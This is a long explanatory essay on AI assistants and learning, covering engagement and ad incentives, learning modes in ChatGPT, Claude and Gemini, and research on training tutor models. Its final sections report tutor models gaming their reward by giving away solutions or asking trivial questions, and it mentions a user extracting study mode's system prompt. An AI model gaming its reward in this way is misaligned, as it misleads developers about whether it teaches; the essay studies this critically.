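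OpenAI makes a related commitment in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how its models should behave. The section "No other objectives" bars the model from pursuing revenue or steering people towards paid plans for OpenAI's benefit. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the section also commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". That wording allows for time that benefits people, which could include an hour of practice, but someone has to judge which time qualifies, and neither document gives a measure for doing so. OpenAI adds that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory.

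In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

This goal doesn't contradict the August statement. A company can pursue more daily users without caring how long they stay, because someone who opens ChatGPT for one minute counts the same as someone who stays for three hours. But a daily-user target is still an engagement target. A junior programmer who asks for a corrected loop every morning counts toward it every day for a year, unless they learn to fix loops in March and stop asking.

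### Advertising in chatbots

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The memo postponed work on advertising, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests of labelled ads below answers for US adults on the free and $8-a-month plans. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) notes that Altman had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, and attributes the reversal to financial pressure, citing internal projections of a $14 billion loss.

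OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Advertising changes what an extra question is worth to the company. An ad-free subscriber pays the same each month whether they ask ten questions or a thousand, and each answer costs the company money to produce. Under an ad-funded plan, each answer is also a place to show an ad, so the company loses some revenue when a user learns to do without the assistant. Students and people early in their careers, who have the most to learn, are probably more likely than most to be on the cheaper plans.

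Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains why its assistant, Claude, will stay free of ads. It argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would create an incentive to optimise for time spent and return visits, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that such incentives tend to grow once they become part of revenue targets.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in the comparison. Its own income, from subscriptions and business contracts, also depends on customers continuing to need the product. Ads help pay for free access, and a learner who can't afford a subscription may benefit more from an assistant with ads than from none.

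OpenAI says in its advertising principles that ads don't influence answers and that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". In its first published results, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Those results are reassuring about the ads themselves, but they don't show what happens to a product when its income depends on how often people use it. Finding that out would require following the product's design over several years.

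### Asking users whether they learned

Surveying users instead of relying on logs can also mislead a team, even if the survey asks about learning rather than satisfaction. Users may make the error the Bjorks describe and judge a method by how smoothly practice goes.

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material in a Harvard physics course. In one, students listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor worked through the problems. In the other, students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The researchers randomly assigned students to one method for a class on one topic, then switched them to the other method for a class on a second topic, so every student experienced both.

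After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a multiple-choice test. Those who had worked on the problems themselves scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. If the department had chosen its teaching method by these ratings, it would have picked the one students learned less from. The test came straight after the class, so the study doesn't show how much either group remembered later.

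The students made a common error. A clear explanation makes each step seem obvious, and people easily mistake following the steps for being able to produce them. A programmer who watches an assistant correct a loop and thinks "of course" makes the same error.

Personalised training by software can produce the same mismatch. In *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* (Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues, 2022), people learned to park a simulated car with an unintuitive joystick. A program compared each person's first attempts with those of an expert system, identified the manoeuvres they were missing, most commonly reversing, and built drills around them. Another group spent about the same time practising manoeuvres one by one, without tailoring to their weaknesses.

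People with the tailored drills improved more, and in the final trials they tried reversing into the space 53% of the time, compared with 27% for other participants. The expert system also reversed in those situations. Yet people who practised untailored manoeuvres rated their training significantly more helpful. A post from the Stanford AI Lab says participants found reversing uncomfortable and frustrating, and concludes that user preference is "a poor proxy for learning gain".

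That experiment alone can't support so strong a conclusion. It was small, and the difference in improvement was only marginally significant (*p* ≈ 0.09), so a gap of that size would appear fairly often even if the drills made no difference. In a second experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, people learned to write Balinese characters with a mouse or trackpad. The tailored drills again led to somewhat more improvement (*p* ≈ 0.06), and this time people also rated them as more helpful. So ratings don't always favour the worse training. They matched the results when the harder practice was pleasant enough, but not when it was frustrating, and a team looking only at ratings couldn't tell which case it was in.

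Users can also misjudge how much an assistant is helping them when they rate it. In an experiment described in the Stanford AI Lab post, people answered college chemistry questions with help from different language models. The models they rated as helpful weren't always the ones that led to more correct answers. The researchers attributed this to misplaced trust in confident language, which lasted until the model made an obvious mistake.

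Telling people in advance that effective practice may feel worse could stop some of them from giving up on it. But their ratings still wouldn't be a good measure of learning, because an explanation can raise the ratings of a useless exercise as easily as those of a useful one.

### Why return visits still matter

Students have to use a tool to learn from it. Khan Academy's AI tutor Khanmigo, for example, has had low use among the students who have it. Learning a skill also takes repeated practice, and because learning lasts longer when practice is spaced out, the number of days students use a tool matters more for learning than their total minutes.

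A less effective course can produce more learning in total if more people stay with it. Suppose 100 people start a demanding course. Twenty are still practising after a month, and each of them gains 10 points on a test, while those who quit gain nothing. The average gain across everyone who started is 2 points. An easier course keeps 50 people, who gain only 6 points each, so its average gain is 3 points. A team that looked only at the people who stayed would choose the demanding course, despite its smaller total gain. This is the best argument for including engagement in a growth objective, but it requires measuring both how many people stay and how much each of them gains.

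Duolingo, the language-learning app, has pursued return visits more systematically than almost any other educational product. Its best-known feature is the streak, a count of consecutive days on which a user has done a lesson. *How Duolingo reignited user growth* (2023), by its former chief product officer Jorge Mazal, describes how the company modelled which metric would do most to increase daily users. The rate at which active users came back had five times the effect of the next best metric. Duolingo then concentrated on streaks, leaderboards and reminders, and its daily users rose 4.5-fold in four years, then passed 50 million by late 2025.

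What those users learn is much less certain. *Evaluating the reading and listening outcomes of beginning-level Duolingo courses* (Jiang, Rollinson and colleagues, 2021) tested 225 people in the United States who had finished the beginners' material in Spanish or French. Their reading and listening scores were similar to those of university students after four semesters. But Duolingo's own researchers led the study, and it left out the many people who gave up. Those who finish such a long course are probably more motivated than the average student.

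Independent studies are smaller and their results less favourable, though still mildly positive. *The effects of a mobile gamification app on elementary students' Spanish achievement and self-efficacy* (Rachels and Rockinson-Szapkiw, 2018) compared Duolingo with a teacher for 164 American primary-school pupils learning Spanish. After 12 weeks, the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly. The researchers didn't assign pupils at random. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the app is as good as a teacher, but it suggests that the pupils who used the app learned something from it.

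Loewen, Crowther and colleagues (2019), in *Mobile-assisted language learning*, followed nine people who studied Turkish on Duolingo for a semester. In this tiny group, those who spent more time on the app tended to learn more. Engagement may have helped them learn, or keener students may have both practised more and learned faster. Participants liked the app's game-like features, but their motivation varied, and some found its teaching materials frustrating.

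None of these studies tests whether the streak itself improves learning. A streak rewards someone for doing a lesson, whatever its difficulty, so a person short of time at 11.50 p.m. has good reason to pick the easiest one. That lesson counts the same as half an hour spent on a difficult new tense. Duolingo can run an A/B test to find out whether a change to the streak brings more people back, but it has to test their language to find out whether they learn anything from the extra visits.

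### Why people leave

User retention is hard to interpret for a product that teaches because people may stop using it for opposite reasons. A programmer might stop using a debugging assistant because its questions are irritating or because they can now find their own bugs, and the usage logs would show the same inactivity in either case.

Suppose that, over three months, 100 programmers use a version of the assistant that gives hints, and another 100 use a version that gives corrected code. The hint version loses 40 people and the other loses 25, so an engagement team would drop the hints because retention is 60% against 75%. But if 20 of the 40 left because they no longer needed help, and none of the 25 did, the hint version lost fewer people to dissatisfaction (20 against 25) and produced 20 programmers who can work alone. Retention then ranks the versions in the wrong order, and measuring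 it more precisely would not reveal the error.

Staying is just as ambiguous, because one person may return having moved on from loops to database design, while another returns with the same loop problem for the tenth time. OpenAI argues that its goals are aligned with its users' because people who get real help will want more of it and subscribe for the long term. That is plausible for tasks people are happy to hand over for good, but if they want to learn a skill and still need the same help a year later, the product has failed to teach them.

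How much this matters depends on the skill. Learning a language takes years, so people who quit Duolingo in the third week have rarely become fluent, and leaving early mostly means they lose practice. But a programmer can learn to spot an off-by-one error in an afternoon. When an assistant teaches short skills like that one, a good lesson may end the user's need for the product, so a fall in return visits could be a good or bad sign.

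## How can an assistant help without doing the learning for the user?

An assistant can help people without doing their learning for them by leaving them the mental steps they want to get better at and handling the rest. For example, it can leave the junior programmer with the faulty loop to work out why the totals are low, but still explain an error message or run the tests. Designers have several techniques for keeping such steps with the user, but a user who just wants the answer can get around most of them, often by going back to an ordinary chat.

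### Making room for the user's own thinking

The simplest technique is to ask the user for an attempt first. When the programmer pastes in the function, the assistant asks which line looks wrong before commenting on the code, which leaves the diagnosis to the programmer. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) that people build abilities by attempting, failing and revising, so a tool that does all this for them may stop the skill from forming. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which people who thought longer before asking for help improved slightly more.

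Some people will type "no idea" just to get past the question. Those who really have no idea would do better to study a worked example and then attempt a similar problem.

An assistant can also ask users to explain a step in their own words, which psychologists call self-explanation. After the programmer fixes the loop, it might ask why `range(1, days)` never reaches the last day. To answer, the programmer has to connect this line to the general rule that Python leaves out the end value, which they will need for the next bug. But in a chat, the assistant's own explanation is often still on the screen, so the programmer can reword it. It is harder to fake an answer to a question the explanation didn't cover, such as how many times a loop over `range(3, 7)` would run (four).

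Asking "does that make sense?" is a poor check of understanding, because a clear explanation can feel like learning. A better check is to give users a new problem after a delay, with the old one out of sight, so that they have to recall the rule and recognise where it applies. If the new problem looks too much like the old one, they can copy the pattern instead.

Gradually withdrawing support, or fading, lets the user practice a different step, deciding what to do next. An assistant teaching database queries might write all but the last line of the first query, all but the last two lines of the next, and so on until the user writes all of it. It is hard to judge when the user is ready for less help. If the software counts only correct answers, someone who needed four hints for each of five problems looks as skilled as someone who needed none. The assistant can avoid that error if it fades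 support based on unaided attempts and restores it when an attempt fails.

When a skill depends on judgement, as in reviewing code or reading a scan, the assistant can make users commit to a view before it shows its own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. A programmer reviewing a colleague's code, for example, would mark the suspicious lines before seeing the AI's marks, then compare the two to find what they missed.

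Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people choosing ingredient swaps to cut a meal's carbohydrates. People either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited for it to appear, or had to ask for it. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment measured how people used the AI's suggestions, so it is evidence that forcing makes them more careful with AI advice, but not that they learn more from it. Users can also get around the design that makes them decide first by entering any guess to reveal the AI's answer.

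### An algebra problem on a hint ladder

A hint ladder offers help in stages, from a nudge to a worked answer, so users can stop as soon as they have enough. Suppose a student has to solve 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 5. The student multiplies the *x* by 3 but not the 4, writes 3*x* − 4 = 2*x* + 5, and gets *x* = 9. The assistant asks the student to put 9 back into the original equation. The left side comes to 15 and the right side to 23, so 9 is wrong. If the student can't see why, the assistant starts giving hints.

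| Hint | What the student sees | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Look at your first line again. What does the 3 multiply?" | Recall the rule, find the mistake and solve the equation |
| 2 | "The 3 multiplies everything inside the bracket." | Apply the rule and solve the equation |
| 3 | "For example, 2(*y* − 5) = 2*y* − 10." | Copy the pattern and solve the equation |
| 4 | "So 3(*x* − 4) = 3*x* − ?" | Multiply 3 by 4 and solve the equation |
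| 5 | "3*x* − 12 = 2*x* + 5, so *x* − 12 = 5 and *x* = 17." | Read the solution |

A student who spots the mistake after the first hint has done almost all the thinking. One who needs the fourth hint has only multiplied 3 by 4 to expand the bracket, but still has to collect the terms. If the student is still stuck, the assistant should show the worked answer, because another question is unlikely to help much and the student can at least study a correct method. The assistant should then set a new problem without hints, such as 5(*x* − 2) = 2*x* + 11, where the answer is 7.

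Suppose another student wants to finish the homework before dinner. This student enters 1 as an attempt, asks for all five hints without reading the first four, and copies down 17, all in about fifteen seconds. The software records an attempt, some hints and a correct answer, much as it would for a student who had struggled through every stage. Researchers who study educational software call this "gaming the system". In a chat, a student can do the same without a hint button by typing "idk" five times, because an assistant that gives more help after each failure also rewards people for failing.

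The designer can add a delay before each hint, require a new attempt between hints, or refuse to count a problem as solved once the student has seen the worked answer. But the student can do something else during the delay and make up numbers for the attempts. Giving the student a new problem without hints is the best safeguard, because an answer copied from the first problem won't solve it. The student could still paste the new problem into a different assistant, so at home this safeguard depends on the student's cooperation.

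### Study mode, learning mode and Guided Learning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched learning features for their chatbots in 2025. Each one is off unless someone chooses it.

OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode on system instructions, text that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says the company wrote the instructions with teachers, scientists and experts in teaching. Simon Willison reports in a blog post, *OpenAI* (2025), that he got ChatGPT to print them. Above all, they tell the model not to do the user's work. The model should find out the user's goals and level, guide the user with questions, hints and small steps, and confirm after the hard parts that the user can restate or use the idea. The instructions also suggest asking the user to teach the material back.

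OpenAI said it chose written instructions for study mode because they are quick to change, even though this meant accepting some mistakes and inconsistent behaviour. It planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later. OpenAI still warns in its help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

As of late 2026, study mode is available on every ChatGPT plan and with every model. Users select it from a menu and can remove it by pressing Backspace or clicking a cross. When it launched, Education Week (2025) reported that OpenAI had no guardrail to keep students from switching it off. OpenAI has since let administrators of some ChatGPT Edu workspaces, the version for educational institutions, require study mode, which removes the menu option. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts can now also set "study hours" during which new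 chats start in study mode.

Neither control applies to Projects (ChatGPT's folders for related chats and files) or to custom versions of ChatGPT. Study hours also don't apply to existing conversations, so a teenager can get an ordinary answer at 7 p.m. by continuing a chat from the afternoon.

Anthropic introduced Claude's learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to everyone that August. Users choose "Learning" from Claude's style menu, and Claude then tries to guide them to their own solution, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. The University of Pittsburgh tells its users that Claude will ask them to put their thinking into words, test their understanding and connect concepts. Users can turn the mode off at any time, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic expands Claude AI learning mode availability* (2025). Unlike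 study mode, it also works inside Projects, which Wonder Tools' *Meet Your New AI Tutor* recommends for learning from one's own documents.

Anthropic also added two styles to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. In the "Explanatory" style, Claude describes the decisions it makes as it writes code. In the "Learning" style, Claude also stops at certain points and leaves a "#TODO" marker where the programmer should write the code, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Expands Claude’s Socratic Learning Mode to All Users and Developers*. This applies the attempt-first technique to real work. It protects the programmer's learning only if Claude leaves the right piece, because a junior programmer who wants to learn about loops gains little from filling in the text of an error message.

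Google's Guided Learning also asks open-ended questions and works through problems step by step. Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, says Google's team found early on that better prompting alone didn't produce a meaningful learning tool. The company therefore trained LearnLM, a family of models for teaching, and built their abilities into Gemini. OpenAI and Google were describing their own products, and neither post includes a comparison that shows which approach works better.

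People start Guided Learning by clicking a button before they type, according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*. A student who wants an answer can skip the button and ask Gemini as usual. In November 2026, Phillips announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that Google was bringing Guided Learning to Search and to Classroom, its software for schools. The Search version was to begin with a trial in American schools, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026).

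Google also plans to switch off Search and three Gemini services for school pupils' accounts until an administrator enables them, though it hasn't set a date. This controls whether pupils can use the AI, but not whether it teaches them or gives them the answer, which is what matters for learning once a school has switched it on.

### Leaving the choice to the user

A separate learning mode rarely gets in the way. A programmer with a deadline can get a corrected loop, then choose hints at the weekend. The mode also makes good teaching available to people who wouldn't know how to ask for it. In Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, an employee says people wanted a companion for understanding ideas but "didn't want to have to be prompt engineers to get it".

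The disadvantage of an optional learning mode is that people have to choose it just when the faster option is most tempting. Suppose the mode raises later unassisted scores by 0.3 SD among students who use it, and one student in ten does. The average gain across everyone offered the mode is then 0.03 SD. By the usual rule of thumb, an experiment would need about 18,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that gain. The coaching tutor in the Turkish trial protected students' exam scores, but the researchers had assigned it to them, so the trial didn't measure how many would have stayed with it if the unrestricted chatbot had been one click away.

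Users can avoid some of this temptation by deciding in advance. For example, teenagers can set ChatGPT's study hours for themselves on Sunday and have them apply to Tuesday's homework. Similarly, a programmer might set aside an hour each week in which the assistant gives hints before fixes.

### Letting the assistant decide

An assistant could instead infer when someone wants to learn, or ought to. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a cautious version, launched in August 2026. When a teenager appears to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can show a reminder and redirect them to study mode. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, says only that these reminders "may suggest" study mode. ChatGPT still gives ordinary answers by default and intervenes only when it detects a possible shortcut.

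An assistant that decides for itself when to teach can reach people who would never open a menu, but it has to guess their intentions from a few words. The same equation might come from a pupil avoiding homework, a parent checking the pupil's answer or a teacher writing a mark scheme. Suppose the assistant flags 80% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 10% of other requests. The share of its flags that are wrong then depends heavily on who is asking. Among 1,000 teenagers' requests for help with schoolwork, of which 300 are shortcuts, it would flag 240 correctly and 70 wrongly. Among 1,000 adults' requests, of which only 50 come from people avoiding something they want to learn, it would flag 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so most of the adults it interrupted would be interrupted by mistake.

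ChatGPT also has to identify which users are teenagers. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* points out that software makes these judgements before any parent is involved. OpenAI uses the age people give or predicts it. An adult mistaken for a teenager has to verify their age through an outside company to leave the teenage version.

A wrong guess about what the user needs does little harm if the assistant only makes a suggestion that the user can dismiss. It does more harm if the assistant withholds the answer, especially from someone with urgent work to finish. But a suggestion that is easier to dismiss also gives less protection to someone who is determined not to think.

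### Teaching people to use an ordinary assistant

The third option is to leave the assistant as it is and teach people to use it well. A programmer who learns to ask for a hint instead of a fix can do so with any chatbot.

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI with 1,053 first-year students in 13 management classes. Some classes played a short game that taught causal reasoning, meaning how to explain why a cause leads to an effect and when it might not. This training had nothing to do with AI, so the trial does not test the approach described here. The other classes answered the same questions about an imaginary city without the lessons or feedback. Everyone then wrote about 180 words of advice on how the university could get former students to notice and buy its merchandise.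 Some classes in each group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for the writing. Three master's students marked each answer out of 5.

| Group | Students | Mark out of 5 | How the answers differed from those with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 249 | 2.09 | – |
| Causal reasoning training | 256 | About the same or slightly lower | Explained more causes (0.55 SD) and gave more conditions under which the advice would fail (0.85 SD); more varied ideas |
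| ChatGPT | 197 | About 2.95 | More ideas and more coherent logic (0.45 SD), but ideas no more distinctive |
| Both | 351 | Similar to ChatGPT alone | More causal explanations, more varied ideas and the most coherent logic |

ChatGPT raised students' marks. The training changed how students argued but didn't raise their marks. The marking scheme covered only how well the advice would make people aware of the merchandise and get them to buy it, and markers tended to give unusual answers lower marks.

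Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people keep using a skill they have learned even when a capable tool is available. The evidence is weak. Just before the task, the researchers reminded the trained students to use their new skills. A language model then scored the reasoning in the finished text, some of which ChatGPT may have written. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says students weren't simply handing over their assignments, but the study didn't trace how they reached their answers. No one tested the students later without AI, so the trial measures assisted performance and can't show whether ChatGPT left them more or less able.

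A smaller trial in Chile tests the third option much more directly. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built a version of ChatGPT for a university econometrics course, using ten semesters of its teaching materials. Before the midterm exam, a random third of students received three messages encouraging them to use it. They became 11 percentage points more likely to use it, but their exam grades were only 0.05 SD higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

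Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly chose about half the students to receive three emails on how to learn with the tool. The emails advised students to work step by step, as if with a tutor, and to verify the answers. They also included prompts for generating practice questions and feedback. These students scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the final than the others, and their chance of passing rose from 65% to about 78%. Among the business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from the questions that required written reasoning, and there was no detectable change on the multiple-choice part.

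This result is striking because three emails take almost no effort to send, but it comes from 289 students on one course. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to about 0.4 SD. The emails also made students more likely to use the tool and may have prompted some to study more, so better use of the AI may not explain the whole gain. The contrast with the midterm is only suggestive, because the final was a different exam with more at stake. However, about a third of the students who weren't sent the emails reported seeing the advice anyway, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

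Teaching people to use AI doesn't always raise their exam scores. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes a semester in which Rojas, an economics instructor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, taught the same course to two classes. One could use AI, with structured training and a requirement to disclose it, and the other couldn't. Particle.news' *AI in Class Changed How Students Learn, Not How They Score* reports that the AI class was more engaged and confident but did no better on supervised paper exams. With only two classes, the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between them, including that the AI class met at a time when students had tended to do worse.

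The two studies also compared different things. In Amherst, one class had AI and training while the other had neither. In Chile, 95% of the students who weren't sent the emails were already using some AI tool, so the trial measured what advice adds once nearly everyone has access. The Chilean comparison is closer to the decision most product teams now face. A team could build the same advice into an ordinary assistant, for instance by offering a practice question after the assistant fixes something, and show it to a random subset of users.

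## How can a model be trained to teach?

Developers can train a model to teach by rewarding conversations that leave a student able to do something new, rather than replies that people like. Training needs thousands of conversations, and nobody can test a real student after each one. So each method uses an indirect measure of learning, such as an expert's rating, a prediction of the student's next answer, or a test given to a second AI that plays the student. Researchers have tested few of the resulting tutors on real students.

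### Why models drift towards answering

A language model first learns to predict text, then learns from people's judgements which replies to favour. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* that both stages push it towards giving answers. The text used in the first stage is full of questions followed directly by answers, and in the second stage people usually judge one reply at a time. When the assistant asks the junior programmer which day the loop reaches last, a rater judging only that reply doesn't see the programmer find the faulty line several turns later.

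Telling a model to act as a tutor only partly corrects this. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o still gave away the solution in 35% of conversations when given such instructions. The training signal has to change in two ways. The first is to include what happens after the tutor's turn, so that a good question can earn credit. The second, which has proved harder, is to make the signal depend on what the student can do without copying an answer.

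### Following teaching instructions

Google's LearnLM models still learn from ratings, but the raters answer a different question. The first version, from May 2024, relied on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. Schools and software companies then told Google that no single definition of good tutoring would suit every subject, age group and culture. Google therefore trained the version described in *LearnLM* (2024) to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer writes, such as "do not reveal the answer", even when a student tries to talk it out of them.

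Each example conversation begins with an instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. The instructions have to be specific, because a model that trains on vague ones learns to ignore them. Raters then judge replies by how well they follow the instruction. As with thumbs-up ratings, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning raises the tutor's predicted score. In its usual form, this last step maximises

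average of *R*(*c*, *h*, *y*) − β × *D*.

Here *c* is the instruction, *h* is the conversation so far, *y* is the tutor's reply and *R* is the reward model's score. *D* measures how much the tutor differs from the model it started as, and β sets how strongly training limits this difference. Google found reinforcement learning much more effective than imitation alone, because the raters' judgements capture subtle differences in how well a reply follows an instruction.

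The team also began mixing its teaching data into Gemini's own training instead of adding it afterwards, so the model could learn to teach without losing other abilities. Some of these improvements went into Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. By May 2025, Google was comparing Gemini itself with rival tutors. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), a language-teaching expert complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers".

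To evaluate the 2024 LearnLM model, experts played learners in 49 scenarios. Other experts compared the transcripts and preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built from, with an average preference strength of 13%. The experts who had played the learners had no substantial preference, and one found LearnLM "a bit patronizing". The team acknowledges that higher scores for teaching may not mean more learning, and LearnLM has since had a classroom trial. LearnLM was rewarded in training for following instructions, so its teaching also depends on someone writing good instructions.

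### Predicting the student's next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, added the student's likely response to the training signal. They used maths conversations in which paid workers had played the tutor and GPT-3.5 had played the student. At each point, they collected several candidates for the tutor's next turn, one from the human tutor and the others from language models, and gave each a score:

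*s* = λ*y* + (1 − λ)*r*.

Here *y* is the probability that the student's next reply will be correct, as predicted by a model trained on tutoring conversations. GPT-4o rated the turn's teaching quality on criteria such as accuracy, useful hints and withholding the final answer, and *r* is that rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight λ was 0.5, so the two counted equally. When two candidates' scores differed by more than 0.1, the researchers used them as a training pair, with the higher-scoring turn preferred.

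They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, by direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. It minimises

loss = −average of log σ(β log[π(*t*₊|*x*) / π₀(*t*₊|*x*)] − β log[π(*t*₋|*x*) / π₀(*t*₋|*x*)]).

The preferred turn is *t*₊, the rejected turn is *t*₋, and *x* is the instructions and conversation so far. π is the probability the model being trained gives a turn, and π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A low β, here 0.1, lets the model move further from its starting point. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred turn more likely, and the rejected turn less likely, than the frozen copy does.

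In one conversation, a student is calculating the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen, but has forgotten to subtract the cost. GPT-4o's next turn calculates the $5 profit on half a dozen and prompts the student for the total. The trained tutor's turn prompts the student for the cost of half a dozen and adds, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" Both turns got 10 out of 10 for teaching, but the predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.59 after GPT-4o's turn and 0.84 after the trained tutor's. The formula gives them scores of 0.795 and 0.92, which are far enough apart for the two turns to form a training pair.

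The example also shows that a tutor can raise *y* just by asking an easier question. Dividing 50 by 2 doesn't test whether the student knows to subtract the cost. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor sometimes asked for simple arithmetic, though its questions usually required more.

On average, the predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.65 for the trained tutor, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. But the same predictor had scored the training examples, so the tutor may partly have learned to score well on that predictor. Two university students who compared the turns without knowing their source also ranked the trained tutor best. However, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.06, and no real students used the tutor.

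### Rewarding a simulated student's success

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded whole conversations instead of single turns. Their tutor, a small open model, discussed a maths problem with Llama 3.1 8B, which played the student. The student model then attempted the problem several times, and the tutor received the reward

*r* = *S* + (*P* − 1) × λ.

*S* is the share of the student's attempts that were correct. *P* is 1 if every AI judge accepted the conversation as good teaching and 0 if any rejected it, for example because the tutor gave away the solution. λ is the penalty for a rejected conversation.

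In the first of two invented dialogues about the equation 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 5, the tutor writes out the solution, *x* = 17. The student model then gets all ten attempts right, but a judge rejects the conversation, so *S* = 1 and *P* = 0. In the second, the tutor asks what the 3 multiplies, and the student model corrects its own first line. It then gets six of the ten attempts right and the judges accept the conversation, so *S* = 0.6 and *P* = 1.

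| Penalty λ | Reward for telling | Reward for guiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 0 = 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.6 |

Telling gets a higher reward when λ is below 0.4, the difference between the two success rates. The researchers ran eight conversations for each problem and made the tutor more likely to say what it had said in the ones with above-average rewards. They also tried a "hard" version, in which every rejected conversation gets a reward of −λ however well the student does.

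| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Hard version, λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% |

Without a penalty, rewarding the student's success tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution. The student model retook the same problem with the whole conversation in its context, so it could copy any answer the tutor had written. For the same reason, the smaller rises in the lower rows aren't evidence of worse teaching.

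A tutor can also avoid stating the solution while leaving the student almost nothing to work out. When penalties were low, tutors took shortcuts such as asking "2+3=?" For the equation above, this would be like asking "*x* = 12 + 5, so what is *x*?" A stricter judge could reject that question, but it would have to decide how much work a tutor must leave, and the right amount varies by student.

### Testing on a new problem

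Macina and colleagues changed the test so that copying would stop paying. After the conversation, their simulated student attempts a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story. The software hides everything the tutor wrote and leaves only the student's own turns, much like an exam in which students may bring their own notes. The reward starts from the gain

Δ = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀),

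where *p*₀ is the share of 16 attempts at the new problem that the student model got right without any tutoring, and *p*₁ is the share after the conversation. If *p*₀ is 0.25 and *p*₁ is 0.55, then Δ = 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4, or 40% of the possible improvement. If the student does worse, Δ is simply *p*₁ − *p*₀. The tutor earns Δ, with a deduction from any gain if it is long-winded, but only if an AI judge finds that everything it stated was correct and that it left the student more than a trivial step. Otherwise it gets a fixed penalty.

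Under this test, the tutor was no longer rewarded more for telling the student the answer than for guiding, but it was still rewarded about as much. A small tutor trained without the judge's two checks gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with them. Yet the simulated student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. The student model did about as well on the new problem after copying an answer as after working one out, so rewarding the gain alone did not discourage the tutor from giving answers away. Each figure comes from a single training run.

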